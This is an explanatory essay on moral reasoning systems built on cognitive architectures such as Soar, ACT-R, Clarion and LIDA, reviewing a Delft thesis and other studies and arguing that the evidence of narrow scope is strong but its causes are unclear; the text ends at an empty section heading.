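# Why moral reasoning systems built on cognitive architectures work only in small simulated worlds

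## What is a cognitive architecture, and how can moral reasoning be built into one?

A cognitive architecture is a fixed, general design for a mind-like program. The design specifies what kinds of memory the program has, how it makes decisions and how it learns, and a programmer adds the knowledge needed for each task. Psychologists use these designs to test theories of the human mind, and computer scientists use them to build agents, which are programs or robots that act on their own. Some researchers have used them to build moral reasoning systems, which are implemented programs that judge actions right or wrong, or use such judgments in choosing what to do.

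Moral reasoning systems built on cognitive architectures work only in small simulated worlds or with a few options that their designers fixed in advance. One possible reason is that the architectures are hard to keep fast, correct and affordable as their knowledge and surroundings grow. Moral considerations may also be hard to state precisely, or a precisely stated morality may take too long to compute. Or the projects may just have been small. To judge between these explanations, a reader needs to know how an architecture works and where moral reasoning can be built into it.

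### Memories, rules and learning

Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, estimate that there are around three hundred cognitive architectures and review 84 of them. They advise readers to distinguish an architecture from the agents that people build in it, because an agent may show only some of the architecture's abilities, or have extra ones that its programmers added. Programmers usually add an agent's moral rules in this way. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes an architecture as task-independent infrastructure. Soar, for example, is one of the two oldest and most widely used architectures, and according to its manual it cannot solve any problem until someone adds knowledge of how to act.

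The program operates on working memory, a small store of facts about the present situation. In both Soar and ACT-R, each fact has three parts: an object, an attribute and a value, such as *kettle, state, boiling*. A separate long-term memory holds facts and past experiences, for instance that the owner takes milk. A fact in long-term memory has no effect on behaviour until the program retrieves it into working memory.

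Knowledge of what to do usually takes the form of production rules, which are rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this." A production rule fires when its conditions match the contents of working memory. The decision cycle is the loop in which the program reads the situation, retrieves knowledge and selects one action.

*An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes two ways in which both architectures learn how to act. Rewards raise or lower numbers attached to rules, and these numbers bias later choices. The program can also compile several steps of reasoning into one new rule, which lets it skip the intermediate steps next time, but learning never alters the architecture itself.

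### One turn of the cycle

Consider a household robot in a kitchen where a kettle has come to the boil. The owner has asked for tea. In Soar, one decision cycle has five phases:

1. **Input.** The sensors add facts to working memory: the kettle is boiling, the kettle is on, a mug with a tea bag stands beside it.
2. **Proposal.** Every rule whose conditions match fires, all in parallel. One rule proposes switching the kettle off. Another proposes pouring the water. A third compares the two and records that, while the kettle is on, switching it off is better than pouring.
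3. **Decision.** A fixed procedure goes through these recorded preferences and selects a single action, here switching off.
4. **Application.** Rules for the selected action fire and write a command for the arm.
5. **Output.** The command goes to the arm, and the cycle starts again.

On the next cycle the kettle is off, so the first rule no longer matches. Soar withdraws that rule's proposal, which leaves pouring. When an architecture models a person, Laird puts one cycle at about 50 milliseconds, so making a cup of tea takes a great many cycles.

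When the rules propose no action, or propose two and give no basis for choosing between them, Soar reaches an impasse. It then creates a substate, a subordinate problem in which it runs the same cycle to decide what to do, for example by working through the likely result of each action. Soar plans and reflects in these substates and has no separate module for either.

### Adding a rule that forbids

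Suppose the designer now adds a moral constraint, a rule that forbids or requires an action in stated circumstances, such as *if a child is within reach of the mug, prohibit pouring*. The rule fires in the proposal phase, once pouring is on the list of candidates, and attaches a "prohibit" preference to it. The decision procedure then works through eight steps. It first checks for any action that a rule has marked as required, then collects the acceptable candidates, removes the prohibited ones, and compares what is left. Pouring is therefore removed before the comparison, however thirsty the owner is. To discourage pouring without ruling it out, the designer would instead write a "worse than" preference or attach a number, and these take effect in the later steps.

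If pouring was the only candidate, the list is now empty and the robot reaches an impasse, so the designer must also give it something else to do, such as waiting or calling the owner. If another rule marks pouring as required, Soar registers a conflict between the two rules and opens a substate, but the architecture contains no principle for settling the conflict.

The constraint also depends on facts that something else must put into working memory. "Within reach" has to come from a sensor reading and a further rule. In one of Laird's robot examples, an object counts as close enough to pick up if it is no more than eight inches away. Somebody has to choose a distance for the child as well. The words carry no meaning for Soar, so a programmer could replace "child" with "teapot" in every rule and sensor label, and the program would run as before.

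Matthias Scheutz, a roboticist at Tufts University, follows this kind of repair much further. Scheutz, in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, starts from a robot with the rule "in situation S, do A", where A is wrong. The obvious remedy is a list of impermissible actions, ImpAct, which the robot checks before acting. The robot may then do nothing, and doing nothing can also be wrong. So the designer adds inaction to the list and has the robot take the best action from the permissible set:

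PermAct(S) = {A : A is applicable in S, and A is not in ImpAct}

This works unless every option, including inaction, is impermissible, which leaves the set empty. The robot could then choose the action with the highest utility, a number for how well an outcome serves its goals. But utility may not reflect how serious each wrong is. If the designer adds moral value to the utility, moral and practical considerations are measured on the same scale, and a robot might leave a badly wounded person behind because carrying them would use too much energy.

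Scheutz concludes that small additions to a decision rule are not enough, and that robots need explicit representations of norms, principles and values, and must reason with them. He uses the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. An implicit ethical agent has precautions that its designers built in for the situations they foresaw. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations and reach a reasonable decision when principles conflict. The kettle robot has a moral rule that anyone can read, but it is closer to an implicit agent because it cannot work out why the rule exists or when an exception would be sensible. Scheutz argues convincingly that a bare list of prohibitions is weak. He gives less reason to think that explicit reasoning would succeed, and he himself writes that it is unclear what human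 moral competence consists of.

### Soar, ACT-R, Clarion and LIDA

Four architectures come up most often in what follows.

**Soar** dates from the early 1980s, and people use it mainly to build capable agents. Its distinctive feature is the impasse. When the program resolves one, it can store the solution as a new rule.

Researchers use **ACT-R** mainly to model people. It fires one rule at a time and restricts working memory to a fixed set of small buffers. In *ACT-R*, Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury (2019) describe a model of driving that predicts when a driver turns and stops, and which parts of the brain are active at each moment.

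Each of **Clarion**'s four subsystems combines explicit, symbolic knowledge with implicit knowledge in neural networks. In *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?*, Sun (2024) explains that one subsystem holds drives such as affiliation, autonomy and deference. These drives set goals, which guide the choice of action.

**LIDA** grew out of a program that assigned US Navy sailors to new jobs. Groups of small processes compete for a limited workspace, and LIDA broadcasts the winning content to its memories and to the part that selects actions.

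*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) traces how agents built on language models now contain versions of many of these mechanisms. Language models are neural networks trained on text to read and write ordinary language.

### What an ethical theory gives a programmer

Philosophers usually sort ethical theories into three families. For a programmer, the main differences are what a theory takes as input and what it returns, and the survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) compares them roughly this way.

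Consequentialism judges an action by its results. A consequentialist program needs a list of possible actions, a prediction of how each would affect everyone involved, and a way to value those effects. It then chooses the action with the highest score. Nearly all the consequentialist systems in the survey score individual acts rather than general rules of conduct. Soar could represent these scores as numeric preferences and make the predictions in a substate where it simulates each action.

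In deontology, an action is right or wrong depending on whether it fits rules or duties. A deontological system takes a description of the action and its circumstances, which may include the intention behind it, and classifies the action as forbidden, permitted or obligatory. The kettle constraint is a very simple deontological rule. Deontology is the easiest family of moral theories to express as production rules, though the survey lists conflicting and imprecise rules among its typical problems.

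Virtue ethics is awkward to program because it starts from the agent's character. *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (2018) defines the best action as the one a virtuous person would perform, so a program needs a model of such a person before it can return anything. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) proposes building a machine whose constitution leads it to act appropriately, instead of searching for an algorithm that picks right actions. Such a constitution does not fit naturally into any single phase of the decision cycle. Clarion's drives are perhaps the closest equivalent, because they influence behaviour before any particular action is considered.

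### Imitating people and acting well

Researchers have used these tools with two aims: to imitate human moral judgment, as part of explaining how the mind works, and to build agents that act well. Kotseruba and Tsotsos make the same distinction for artificial intelligence generally. A system meant to think like a person should make the errors people make, while one meant to think rationally should reach consistent and correct conclusions.

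One of Scheutz's examples shows how much imitating people's moral decisions can differ from making the right ones. A care robot looks after a largely immobile patient who wakes in severe pain and asks for medication. The robot must consult a remote supervisor before giving any, but the connection is down. The medication would be harmless. Scheutz expects a human carer's choice to depend on factors such as how bad the pain is, how much empathy the carer has, and whether the carer could justify breaking the rule afterwards. A model that imitates carers succeeds if it gives the medication about as often as they do and for similar reasons, even if most carers wrongly refuse.

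The designers of a robot that is meant to act well need a standard for the right choice, which a survey of carers cannot provide. They must take it from a theory, a professional code or their own judgment, and people often disagree about the answer in dilemmas like this one. A close match with experimental data is therefore good evidence for a model of human judgment but weak evidence that a robot would behave well. In practice, the aims of modelling human judgment and building a well-behaved robot overlap. Scheutz wants robots to handle such situations in human-like ways, partly because people manage them without exact figures for every benefit and drawback.

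### Why researchers chose these architectures

One attraction of cognitive architectures is their likeness to human thought, which is the whole point of the first aim. Sun argues that this likeness also helps with the second, because human-like motives would bring an agent's behaviour closer to human values.

The other main argument concerns transparency. Bickley and Torgler (2023), in *Cognitive architectures for artificial intelligence ethics*, expect future systems to face dilemmas that their makers did not foresee and could not write rules for in advance. When such a system chooses wrongly, people will need to find out how it reached its decision so that they can correct it and assign responsibility. An architecture helps, on their view, because it separates functions such as setting goals, planning and acting, and an investigator can examine each in turn. In the kettle case, an engineer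 can list the rules that fired, find the one that prohibited pouring, and change it.

The argument is strongest for hand-coded rules, which are easy to read largely because a person wrote them. It weakens as a system learns. In Soar and ACT-R, the numbers that learning adjusts lie outside working memory, and Laird notes that the agent's own rules cannot inspect them. An agent could report which rules matched but not the numbers that decided the choice. Clarion's implicit level is a neural network, the sort of component critics call a black box. The inspectable steps that Bickley and Torgler value are therefore in some tension with the ability to handle dilemmas that nobody hard-coded.

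### Small worlds and short lists

"Narrow" can mean that a system has a small environment, with few kinds of object, person and event, or a small choice set, with few actions to choose from at a given moment. The two often occur together, but a program might read a complete hospital record and return only "treat" or "refer", which gives it a rich environment and a choice set of two.

Counting options can also mislead, because the number can grow without adding any new kind of action. The standard exercise in the Soar manual has three blocks on a table, and the program begins with six possible moves, since each block can go on top of either of the others. With ten blocks on the table, the same rule would propose ninety moves, but the program could still only move blocks, because the designer wrote no rule for anything else.

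In a small environment, it is easy to get the conditions of a moral rule right, because nothing turns up that the designer did not put there. Scheutz objects that the real world is open, so people, objects and events that no designer anticipated keep appearing. This matters less for a model of human judgment, because researchers typically check cognitive models against small laboratory experiments, as Sun points out. A model of such an experiment only has to include what the volunteers encountered.

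A system with a small choice set does not have to generate options itself. A human carer whose patient is in pain and whose connection is down might go next door to borrow a telephone. The care robot cannot choose that option unless one of its rules proposes it, however good its moral reasoning about the two options it has.

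## How narrow are the existing systems, and how good is the evidence?

The main evidence on how narrow these systems are comes from *How suited are cognitive architectures for implementing moral reasoning?* (2025), a literature review that Wojciech Hajdas wrote as a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology. He collected nine working systems and found that they typically run in highly constrained simulations or have very little freedom of choice. Each uses a different architecture, most of their options are hard-coded, and researchers have no standard set of test cases for comparing them.

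### How the review selected its studies

Hajdas searched IEEE Xplore, Scopus, Web of Science, the ACM Digital Library and SpringerLink for papers that contained both a word beginning with "moral" or "ethic" and one of the terms "cognitive architecture", "ACT-R", "SOAR" or "LIDA". He named those three architectures because they are popular, and left out the others for lack of time. "Soar" is also an ordinary English verb, so the search returned many humanities papers, which he discarded based on their titles. He found eight more candidates on other websites.

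To qualify, a paper had to be in English and describe an implemented system that deals with moral reasoning. The system had to use an established cognitive architecture or a new framework that imitates human cognition, and it could not use a neural network. Nine studies, published from 2013 to 2024, qualified. Three model human moral judgment, and six describe agents that are meant to act well.

Hajdas then asked how suitable the architectures are for moral reasoning. He defines suitability as a subjective measure that combines the systems' scale and abilities, the difficulties their builders met, and the builders' attitudes to the results. He concludes that the architectures are "conditionally suitable". That verdict rests partly on the builders' optimism, which deserves little weight because researchers rarely publish a system to report that the idea behind it was bad. His findings about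 what the systems can do and how their builders tested them do not depend on anyone's attitude.

### The nine systems

The table compares the nine systems, starting with the three models of human judgment. Most of the information comes from the summaries in Hajdas's appendices. The ACT-R row comes from *A Storytelling Robot Managing Persuasive and Ethical Stances via ACT-R* by Augello, Città and colleagues (2021). The row for DIARC, an architecture for robots, comes from *An Integrated Approach to Context-Sensitive Moral Cognition in Robot Cognitive Architectures* by Jackson, Li and colleagues (2021). The trolley problem in the Clarion row is a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone intervenes in a way that kills one.

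| System | Environment | Choice set | Who supplied the moral evaluation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarion | Versions of the trolley problem | A rating of how permissible an action is | Designers, from two psychological theories | Comparison with people's ratings and response times |
| eBICA | A small group of agents with a social hierarchy | Hit, yield, greet or ignore | Designers, as preset "normal" values | Comparison of all-agent groups with groups that included people |
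| MONE | A microworld with food, some of it belonging to others | Take and eat an object, or leave it | Learned from reactions in the simulation | Count of stolen apples over three runs; comparison with brain research |
| ACT-R | An online conversation about COVID-19 rules and vaccines | Prewritten remarks | Designers, as an "open-minded" setting | Questionnaire for 63 participants |
| DIARC | Four rooms in a university building | Make a noise, take a picture, report who is there | Designers, as one rule about washrooms | Planning with recorded sensor data |
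| LIDA | Simulated home care | Finish feeding a patient, or respond to a call | Designers, as simple constraints | Disputed (see below) |
| Soar | A household with data on each person's health | Grant a request for food, refuse it, or offer something else | Designers, as scores based on Asimov's laws of robotics | Check that the program chose the highest score |
| ARCADIA | A grid with two coloured keys and a base | Keep the green key, or pick up the yellow one | Designers, who defined taking the yellow key as immoral | Check that the agent kept the green key |
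| Cogent | A simulated drone mission | Whether to carry out a lethal strike | Designers, as duties in one agent and utilities in another | Inspection of the agent's reasoning on screen |

No choice set in the table has more than four options, apart from Clarion's rating scale and the ACT-R robot's stock of remarks. The designers supplied the moral evaluation in every system except MONE, which learns its own but handles only one kind of moral situation, stealing.

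Having only a short list of options matters little in the Clarion model, since the people it imitates were also only rating actions. It matters more for the Soar robot, which is meant for homes. A person there who asks for unsuitable food might be joking, confused or preparing a meal for a guest. The robot has only three possible replies and a health record to work with, which leaves out most of what a human helper would consider.

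### What the tests can establish

The Clarion study has the most informative test. *Two Models of Moral Judgment*, by Bretz and Sun (2018), tests two models, each based on a different theory, against human data. One model reproduced some of the pattern in the data but failed on impersonal dilemmas, such as those where a person presses a button instead of pushing someone. The other matched all the main features of the data. Success on this test counts as evidence because a model could fail it.

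Most tests of agents meant to act well were much easier to pass. In the Soar study, a run succeeded if the robot ranked its options and chose the highest-scoring one. That confirms that the program follows its decision rule but gives no reason to think the scores are morally right. The ARCADIA agent succeeded by keeping the key that its designers had defined as the good one. Jackson and colleagues gave the DIARC planner a rule against taking pictures in washrooms and reported that, as expected, it refused to plan a picture there.

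Of these six agents, only the one built with ACT-R was tested with human participants. Augello and colleagues recruited volunteers, mainly through Facebook groups and WhatsApp, to talk with a simulated robot about masks and vaccines. During the conversation, the robot asked them to imagine being allergic to mask material. The program randomly turned the open-minded setting on or off before each conversation. When it was on, the robot could suggest distancing and handwashing instead of a mask. Afterwards, volunteers rated how much imagining the allergy had helped them re-evaluate their opinions. Those who talked with the open-minded robot gave higher scores, averaging more than 7.5 out of 10.

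Random assignment makes this reasonable, if small-scale, evidence about persuasion. It is much weaker evidence about moral reasoning, because the designers had written both the exception for allergies and the robot's response to it. The robot also used arguments that the designers describe as informally invalid, such as appeals to what most people think. Augello and colleagues acknowledge that their robot cannot work out when such techniques are ethically acceptable, and leave that problem to future research.

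### Why there is no shared benchmark

Weak testing is common in machine ethics, not just in systems built on cognitive architectures. *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, the 2020 survey by Suzanne Tolmeijer and colleagues at the University of Zürich, covers 49 papers describing 48 systems, most of which do not use a cognitive architecture. More than half of the papers contained no evaluation or only an informal one, typically a few example scenarios. About half of the rest used tests, and the others used formal proofs. Few researchers released their code, so their work is hard for others to repeat.

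Only 27 per cent of the systems processed their input automatically. For the rest, a person had to prepare each case by hand, for instance by translating it into logic or assigning numbers to it. That person had to decide which facts to include, and recognising that a fact matters morally is often the hard part, so less of the moral reasoning can be credited to the program.

These figures describe the field before 2020. In Hajdas's review, the later studies of systems built on cognitive architectures show little sign of improvement. The ARCADIA study, which involved two keys, dates from 2024.

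A benchmark needs correct answers, and it is not obvious where they should come from. Tolmeijer and colleagues consider three sources. Ordinary people's opinions differ between cultures, and a majority can be badly wrong, as majorities once were about slavery. Experts in ethics disagree with one another. The law does not address most everyday questions, including most lies.

They add that these difficulties are easy to exaggerate. Hard dilemmas are rare in ordinary life, and in many kinds of work experts and the public largely agree on what behaviour is acceptable. They therefore recommend a separate benchmark for each domain, made up of typical cases on which its experts agree. This seems right for an agent like the LIDA carer. Experienced nurses could probably agree on many cases in which one patient calls while another is eating, and researchers could give the same cases to a Soar agent.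 If so, benchmarks are lacking partly because people disagree about ethics and partly because nobody has done the work of collecting the cases on which experts agree.

### How reliable is the review?

Hajdas did the review alone in ten weeks. He first copied out the passages in each paper that were relevant to his questions, then put the same questions to NotebookLM, a Google tool that uses a language model to answer questions about a document with supporting quotations. He checked the quotations by hand and saw that the tool often found passages he had missed. He did not verify the original researchers' claims, and he left his full table of quotations out of the thesis, so readers cannot trace his summaries to specific passages.

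The Zürich survey had more safeguards. Three people classified the ethical theories and two classified the technical details. The team then sent a draft to 45 authors whose papers it covered. Of the 18 who replied, 12 proposed changes or extra citations, most of them minor. A student working alone without such checks was likely to make some mistakes.

One trivial mistake is that Hajdas reports 64 participants in the ACT-R study, while the study's abstract and results section both report 63. He also writes that the robot stops insisting on masks when a user reports an allergy, but in the study the robot asks the user to imagine an allergy.

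His account of the DIARC study is less accurate. He describes a physical robot that enforces social distancing, enters rooms to photograph the occupants and can justify a refusal. Jackson and colleagues did use a real robot's sensors, but they recorded the data in advance and played it back during the test. The robot did not carry out any of the plans, and they left spoken refusals based on the planner's output as a goal for later work. Their paper mentions the pandemic because they wanted to avoid gathering students together.

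The errors about the two 2021 studies make the systems look more capable than they were, so correcting them strengthens the finding that the systems are narrow. It is less certain how well the builders tested the LIDA agent. Hajdas found a simulation in the LIDA study but no specific method of evaluation, whereas Tolmeijer and colleagues classify the study as having tested its system against laws.

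Hajdas also seems to have applied his selection rules inconsistently. He excluded systems with neural networks, yet Clarion stores its implicit knowledge in them, and they appear in the title of Sun's *Moral Judgment, Human Motivation, and Neural Networks* (2013). MONE stands for "MOral Neural Engine", and its designer wanted to reproduce the brain structures behind moral cognition. Two of the three models of human judgment therefore appear to break the rule. Enforcing it would have removed the best-tested system in his sample. He might also have found more systems if he had dropped the rule.

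The list of nine studies is also incomplete. Hajdas omits a model of moral behaviour in ICARUS, another cognitive architecture, and MoralDM, a program that combines fixed moral rules with a comparison of outcomes. However, both pre-2019 agents in the table, the LIDA carer and the Soar robot, also appear in the Zürich survey, which is some reassurance about his search. By his count, two of his nine studies appear in an earlier survey of artificial moral agents by José-Antonio Cervantes and colleagues, which did not focus on cognitive architectures.

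Later surveys do not fill the gap. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024) focuses on agents that learn from rewards. It describes the Zürich survey as the only previous systematic review of machine ethics, and warns that any review of the field will probably be incomplete because the field's boundaries are unclear.

The incomplete list matters most for the claim that researchers do not reuse one another's architectures. Each of Hajdas's nine studies uses a different architecture, which he takes as a sign that architectures are hard to learn and that knowledge does not transfer well between projects. But research groups do build on their own work. Jackson and colleagues built on earlier DIARC research into robots that refuse commands, and used the same components for dialogue and for managing goals. Sun had written about moral judgment in Clarion five years before the study that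 Hajdas included.

Reuse between groups does seem rare. Augello and colleagues wrote in 2021 that theirs was the first approach to robot ethics within a well-established, unifying cognitive architecture, although the Soar home robot was already four years old.

### Hajdas's explanation for the narrow scope

Hajdas attributes the narrow scope to technical limits on scaling cognitive architectures and to the theoretical difficulty of stating complex moral reasoning precisely enough for a program. He adds that, in practice, architectures take a long time to learn and are hard to connect to other software, which may be why many researchers settle for simple prohibitions.

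He infers all these causes from the pattern in the nine studies and from general knowledge of the field. He did not time any of the programs, run one in a larger environment, or try to encode an additional moral principle. He writes that a close analysis of the architectures' mechanisms was beyond the scope of the review. He is mostly cautious, writing that the narrowness "may stem from" the complexity of moral reasoning and that combining a complex tool with a complex task "might be the main cause" of the unimpressive results. He states the technical and theoretical causes without qualification only in his list of key findings.

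His sample could not have separated the possible causes anyway, because all nine systems are small and there is no large one to compare them with. Even if the architectures scaled well and morality were easy to formalise, the table might look much the same if every team had only a few people and a short grant.

The builders' own explanations are a little more informative, and they differ. According to Hajdas's summary, the LIDA researchers chose simple constraints because fuller ethical theories were too difficult to implement, especially when an action affects several people, and they cited both computational and design problems. For the two teams from 2021, part of the narrowness came from the COVID-19 pandemic. Restrictions kept Augello and colleagues from bringing participants into the laboratory to meet a physical robot, and the pandemic also led Jackson and colleagues to work from recorded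 data.

Hajdas also reports that every team started with a particular moral behaviour or research question and then picked an architecture to suit it. None set out to learn how much moral reasoning an architecture could support. The ARCADIA researchers built less than they had planned, but he does not say why. The nine studies are therefore good evidence that nobody in the sample had built a broad system, but weak evidence that anyone who tried would fail.

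## How do the systems that imitate human moral judgment work?

In the usual version of the trolley problem, a person can save five people by hitting a switch that sends the trolley onto another track, where it kills one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of hitting the switch and disapprove of pushing, although each action saves five people and kills one. A program that imitates human moral judgment has to reproduce this difference, and its designers need a theory of what causes it.

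### Two theories of the footbridge case, both built in Clarion

The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues explained the difference as a conflict between emotion and reason. The thought of pushing someone to their death provokes a quick emotional reaction, while the calculation that five lives outweigh one is slower and more deliberate. Hitting a switch provokes less emotion, so people usually follow the calculation. Cohen and Quinlan, in *Why moral judgments change across variations of trolley-like problems*, object that this theory predicts only which way judgments differ between cases. Bretz and Sun, in *Two Models of Moral Judgment*, turned the theory into a Clarion program that produced numerical results. They also built a rival program based on Clarion's account of motivation.

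A modeller must first describe each dilemma as a set of features, because Clarion does not take stories as input. These features might include the number of people in danger and whether the person acting pushes the victim or presses a button. Both programs return a permissibility rating and a simulated response time.

According to Hajdas, the emotion-against-reason model uses Clarion's subsystems for action and for reasoning. One process quickly reaches an emotional, deontological verdict, such as that nobody may push the stranger, while a slower one weighs the consequences. On this theory, people who approve of pushing should take longer to answer because they have to overcome their first reaction.

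The motivation-based model drops the strict division between emotion and reason and starts from Clarion's drives. Sun explains that a person's own tendencies partly determine how strongly a situation activates these drives, and that a subsystem that regulates the other subsystems then selects the goal that guides the response. On the footbridge, one person's aversion to harming the stranger might outweigh the wish to save five people, while another person's might not. Implicit and explicit processes interact throughout, so a gut feeling can support a calculation as well as oppose it.

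Bretz and Sun compared the programs with the data that had originally supported the emotion-against-reason theory, and with a wider range of findings. The motivation-based model succeeded on impersonal, press-a-button dilemmas, where the emotion-against-reason model failed. A plausible reason is that the emotion-against-reason theory relies on emotional conflict, and these dilemmas arouse little emotion.

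The distinction between personal and impersonal harm also involves more than one factor. In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) studied personal force, which is present when the agent's own muscles generate the force that hits the victim. Personal force influenced people's judgments separately from physical contact and closeness, and its effect depended entirely on what the agent intended. A model with a single label for "personal" harm could not reproduce that result because it could not represent intention.

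Both programs run in Clarion, so the difference in fit is evidence about the two theories of moral judgment. It is weaker evidence for Clarion itself, which could also express the losing theory. Bretz and Sun wrote both programs, and the winner follows Sun's own approach. A supporter of Greene might have built a better version of the loser. The second model may also be more adjustable, because the strength of its drives varies between people, and more adjustable models usually fit more easily.

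Hajdas reports that Bretz and Sun recommend that later work allow for cultural differences and explore the drives and goals that matter in everyday moral situations.

### Moral Coppélia's duties and emotions

One way to guard against a model that is too adjustable is to fit it to some people's answers and then use it to predict other people's. Researchers in Amsterdam did this with Moral Coppélia, which extends a model of emotion and decision-making called Silicon Coppélia. Their earlier tests, on medical dilemmas, were much less demanding.

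Pontier and Hoorn (2012), in *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*, gave the program three duties from medical ethics: respect for the patient's autonomy, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and beneficence (doing good). The program scores each option by multiplying two numbers for each duty and adding the results:

Morality(action) = Σ (belief that the action serves the duty × weight of the duty)

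The weights are 1 for autonomy, 0.74 for non-maleficence and 0.52 for beneficence. In each of six cases, a patient refuses treatment and the program must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. One patient has a life-threatening infection but refuses an antibiotic out of an irrational fear of medication. Trying again scores −0.5 for autonomy and 1 for each of the other duties, for a weighted total of −0.5 + 0.74 + 0.52 = 0.76. Accepting the refusal totals −0.76, so the program recommends trying again. The ethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, whose analysis served as the standard, give the same answer.

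In the next case, a patient refuses the same drug because of long-standing religious beliefs. Accepting the refusal scores a full 1 for autonomy, but its total is still only −0.26, so the formula would again rank trying to change the patient's mind higher. Buchanan and Brock think the health worker should respect this refusal. Pontier and Hoorn get that answer by adding a rule that gives two extra points to any option that fully respects autonomy.

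The program agreed with the ethicists in all six cases, but this is weak evidence that it can reason about medicine. Pontier and Hoorn took both the belief values and the correct answers from Buchanan and Brock. The medical consensus they cite settles the order of the three weights but not their exact values, which can change the program's recommendation. In the sixth case, a man refuses safe surgery on a large facial growth because he has resigned himself to being an outcast. Trying again to persuade him scores −0.5 for autonomy, 0 for non-maleficence and 1 for beneficence. The program therefore recommends it only if beneficence weighs more than 0.5, and its weight is 0.52.

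Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues, in *Moral Coppélia*, describe a later version that divides autonomy into two parts. Negative autonomy is freedom from interference, and positive autonomy is the ability to make a considered choice:

Autonomy = positive autonomy × negative autonomy

Positive autonomy = information × cognitive functioning × reflection

Because the program multiplies these values, a patient with no information about a decision has no autonomy in making it, even if no one interferes. Negative autonomy is a weighted sum of physical integrity, mental integrity and privacy, so losing some privacy reduces it without necessarily eliminating it. The program's decisions agreed with the verdicts of Dutch health judges, who sometimes allowed short-term coercion so that a patient could make considered choices later. As with the ethicists, this agreement depends on someone first representing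 each case with suitable numbers.

This version also includes emotion. It chooses actions by expected satisfaction, a weighted sum of an action's morality, its usefulness to the agent and its expected effect on the agent's feelings. With emotion included, the program treats the footbridge and trolley cases differently, as people do. Pontier and colleagues attribute the difference to distance, because the stranger on the bridge is close by. But Greene and colleagues had already separated the effects of personal force and closeness. The program may therefore match people's answers for the wrong reason, and comparing answers on two dilemmas would not reveal the mistake.

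In the test with human participants, 153 people read four scenarios about crime and estimated how likely they were to make the criminal choice. They also rated the risk and their negative feelings about the decision, and completed a measure of honesty and humility. Pontier and colleagues created an agent for each person, tuned the program on half of the sample and predicted the choices of the other half. Prediction error was fairly low, and the full model did better than versions that used only moral, only rational or only emotional factors.

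This is a better test than the medical cases because extra adjustable parts do not guarantee accurate predictions for new people. It supports the view that all three factors contribute to such choices. But the participants had already judged the risk and reported their feelings, so the program did not have to derive either from the scenario. They were also predicting their own behaviour, and a person can expect to commit a crime while believing it is wrong.

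### Keeping one's place in eBICA

In eBICA, which Alexei Samsonovich proposed in 2013, moral judgment takes place within a group. The agents form emotional opinions, or appraisals, of one another and of themselves. Each agent can hit another, yield to it, greet it or ignore it. A moral schema sets a "normal" value for an agent's opinions about itself. When the actual value differs from the normal one, the schema changes the probabilities of the four actions to bring the value back to normal. For example, if a subordinate keeps ignoring a high-ranking agent, the schema might make the high-ranking agent less likely to yield and more likely to hit.

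According to Hajdas, Samsonovich concluded from his tests that moral schemas can reproduce human-like behaviour such as maintaining a hierarchy. Samsonovich gave no performance figures. Many different rules could produce a stable hierarchy, so producing one with moral schemas is not strong evidence that people have them.

A fairer test compares versions of the model with different mechanisms. Tsarkov, Yenikeyev and colleagues later did this with a virtual penguin that 20 college students kept as a pet, with and without a virtual-reality headset. The results supported the eBICA framework, but the aim was believable behaviour, which a penguin can show without making decisions as a person would.

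### Learning not to take the apple

Samsonovich preset the normal values in eBICA. Alessio Plebe, a cognitive scientist at the University of Messina, wanted a model to learn a moral rule from other people's reactions instead. His 2014 paper, *A Neural Model of Moral Decisions*, described an early version of the system that became MONE.

The agent sees a simple scene containing either an apple or a plus-shaped object, and can collect the object or ignore it. Only the apple tastes good. Apples in the bottom right quarter of the scene belong to someone else, whose sad and angry face appears as a reaction to theft. The agent consists of sheets of artificial neurons named after parts of the brain. The orbitofrontal sheet connects the sight of an object with its taste, and the amygdala sheet responds to the angry face. A ventromedial prefrontal sheet of only 144 neurons combines their signals.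 Each neuron's activity follows roughly this equation:

activity = f(incoming signals + excitation from neighbours − inhibition from neighbours)

Constants set the strength of each term, and *f* keeps the result within limits. Learning strengthens the connections between neurons that are active together.

Training had two stages. In the first, the model learned about food, and the amygdala played no part. After 5,000 rounds, the model grasped apples about 60 per cent of the time. By the end of the stage, it grasped them about 90 per cent of the time, compared with less than 5 per cent for the plus shape. In the second stage, Plebe introduced the angry face. By the end, the model took forbidden apples less than 1 per cent of the time but still took more than 90 per cent of the free ones.

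Plebe built in the brain areas, the connections between them, the pleasant taste, the boundary of the owner's property and the last step of the decision. For that last step, he sorted scenes into three classes (free apple, forbidden apple and neutral object) and found which prefrontal neurons responded most distinctively to each. The program checks which class's neurons are most active and looks up the agent's action in a fixed list, which pairs free apples with collecting and the other two classes with ignoring. If Plebe had swapped the entries for free and forbidden apples, the agent would have stolen the forbidden apples and ignored the free ones, even with the same trained network.

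The network therefore learned to tell the two kinds of apple apart, and Plebe's list turned that distinction into restraint, so his claim that the model learned a moral rule is too strong. He is otherwise modest about the work. He expects it to contribute little to moral science, and notes that the model leaves out relevant brain areas such as the hippocampus.

Plebe (2015) introduced MONE in *Neurocomputational model of moral behaviour*. According to Hajdas, each of its three successive simulations added variables for the agent's internal state, such as hunger, which gives the agent a reason to break the rule. The agent behaved better over time.

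Plebe concluded that moral reasoning requires an intact amygdala, and that balancing drives against moral norms depends on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Both conclusions agree with brain research, but he had used that research to decide what each area would do in the 2014 version of the model. In that version the amygdala registered anger, so it would have been surprising if the model had worked well without it. The simulations show that a mechanism of this kind can work, but they include no comparison with the choices of real people tempted to steal.

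They also don't explain how a person tells a moral rule from any other rule that people enforce with anger. If people became angry whenever an agent shared food, it would presumably learn not to share. Humans sometimes learn such rules too, but they can also conclude that the angry people are wrong.

### Is moral thinking just ordinary thinking?

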